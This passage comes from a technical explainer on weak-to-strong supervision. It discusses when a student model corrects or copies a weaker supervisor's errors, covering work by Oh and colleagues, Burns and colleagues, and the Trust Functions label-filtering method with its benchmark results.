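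The choice of student matters as much as the data. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly, with no disagreement and no gain. This student isn't robust, because a paraphrase without the key word changes its answer. Robustness at every neighbour is a severe requirement, so Lang and colleagues require only that the student give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. Expansion must then hold even if we ignore a small fraction of the links between neighbours.

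The test covers only two classes of one dataset, and the values of c come from a heuristic search that may have missed sets with weaker expansion. Measuring c also requires true labels, to separate the supervisor's correct labels from its wrong ones. A developer therefore cannot check the theorem's main condition on a task that nobody can grade, though the theorem can explain a correction on a task with known answers.

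### Corrections that disappear with further training

A student may correct a supervisor's error early in training and later learn to copy it. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that the early correction can occur in a small neural network. Their inputs imitate images that contain easy clues to the correct class, such as a dog's face, hard clues, such as its tail, or both. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy clues, so it guesses when an input has only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds.

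The student learns the hard clues from inputs that contain both easy and hard clues. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy clue, and the student can then apply the hard clue where the supervisor guessed. With enough data, at some point in training the student predicts the true answer on every training input, so it disagrees with the supervisor on those inputs exactly where the supervisor's label is wrong. At that point, the student's error on new inputs is also close to zero.

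The proof stops at this point, but in a simulation with 20,000 training inputs, the student's accuracy then declined as it fitted more of the labels. Oh and colleagues suggest that correctly labelled inputs have little further influence once the student fits them well, while the wrong labels continue to influence it. The wrong labels can eventually outweigh the correct ones and make the student forget the hard clues.

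With smaller samples of 75 or 2,000 inputs, the student instead ended up fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. The student trained on 75 inputs stayed close to its supervisor's 85.1% accuracy on new inputs, but the one trained on 2,000 surpassed it. Disagreement on the training inputs was zero in both cases, so it could not have distinguished the two students.

Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern with altered images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 training inputs, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.0 points over the five runs at each size, so the drop in its advantage from 2.4 to 0.7 points is uncertain.

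Burns and colleagues saw students lose accuracy in real fine-tuning too. When they trained models to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. On the other language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. It also recovered 10 points more than stopping when the student best matched the supervisor on held-out data, so agreement with the supervisor was a poor guide to when the student was most accurate.

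In the theorem by Oh and colleagues, the student's rate of disagreement with the supervisor on the training inputs equals the supervisor's error rate at the best moment in training. A developer who knew that error rate could look for a time when the two rates match, but by the same counting argument, a match doesn't prove that the student is right where the two models disagree.

### Learning when to trust the supervisor

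Another recent method scores the supervisor's labels before the student trains on them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate whether a label is correct, using the supervisor's internal activations as it finishes its answer. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, then scores the supervisor's labels on a different dataset that has no true labels. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels. Since the method doesn't use disagreement with the student, it could in principle remove errors that the student would otherwise copy.

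For multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and applied it to five other benchmarks. About 98% of the labels it selected were correct. They compared it with several other ways of choosing the same number of examples, including keeping only questions on which two supervisors agreed. The next table gives the students' average accuracy in four of the eight comparisons. OLMo2-1B supervised the OLMo students, and Qwen3-0.6B supervised the Qwen students.

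| Student | Random selection | Two supervisors agree | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

In five of the eight comparisons, students trained on trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on true labels, and in one they were significantly better. Filtering by agreement between supervisors was less useful, and for the larger Qwen students it was worse than random selection. Shared mistakes could explain this, because the filter keeps any error that both supervisors make. It might also select questions too easy to teach the student much.

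Removing errors is only part of the trust function's advantage. On chess puzzles, it also favoured easier positions, which might help a student learn. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this by choosing puzzles at random with the same spread of difficulty. This improved results for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but not for those with 8 and 14 billion, so easier puzzles can explain only some of the advantage.

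In chess, the answer key was not always reliable either. Of the labels that the trust function selected, 4.7% differed from it. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those labels with the official answers, students of all four sizes became less accurate, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The chess engine Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move above the official one. Some apparent supervisor errors were thus good alternative moves, and a student would have gained nothing by "correcting" them.

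Trust functions reduce the need for true labels on the new task but don't remove the need for them altogether. The initial training requires a labelled dataset from a similar task, and the scores became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. To decide how many labels to accept, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use a small labelled sample from the new task. If n labels in that sample score above a threshold, the true error rate among such labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

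observed error rate + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

With 600 such labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 5 percentage points. In one test with a 10% limit on the error rate, the procedure accepted 16.1% of the available labels, and their actual error rate stayed below the limit. The formula strictly applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but several thresholds were compared on the same sample.

A trust score could also help settle an individual dispute between student and supervisor. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues evaluated the scores on the supervisor's labels in general, not specifically on those a student disputes. If the disputed questions are harder than average, the scores may be less accurate on them.
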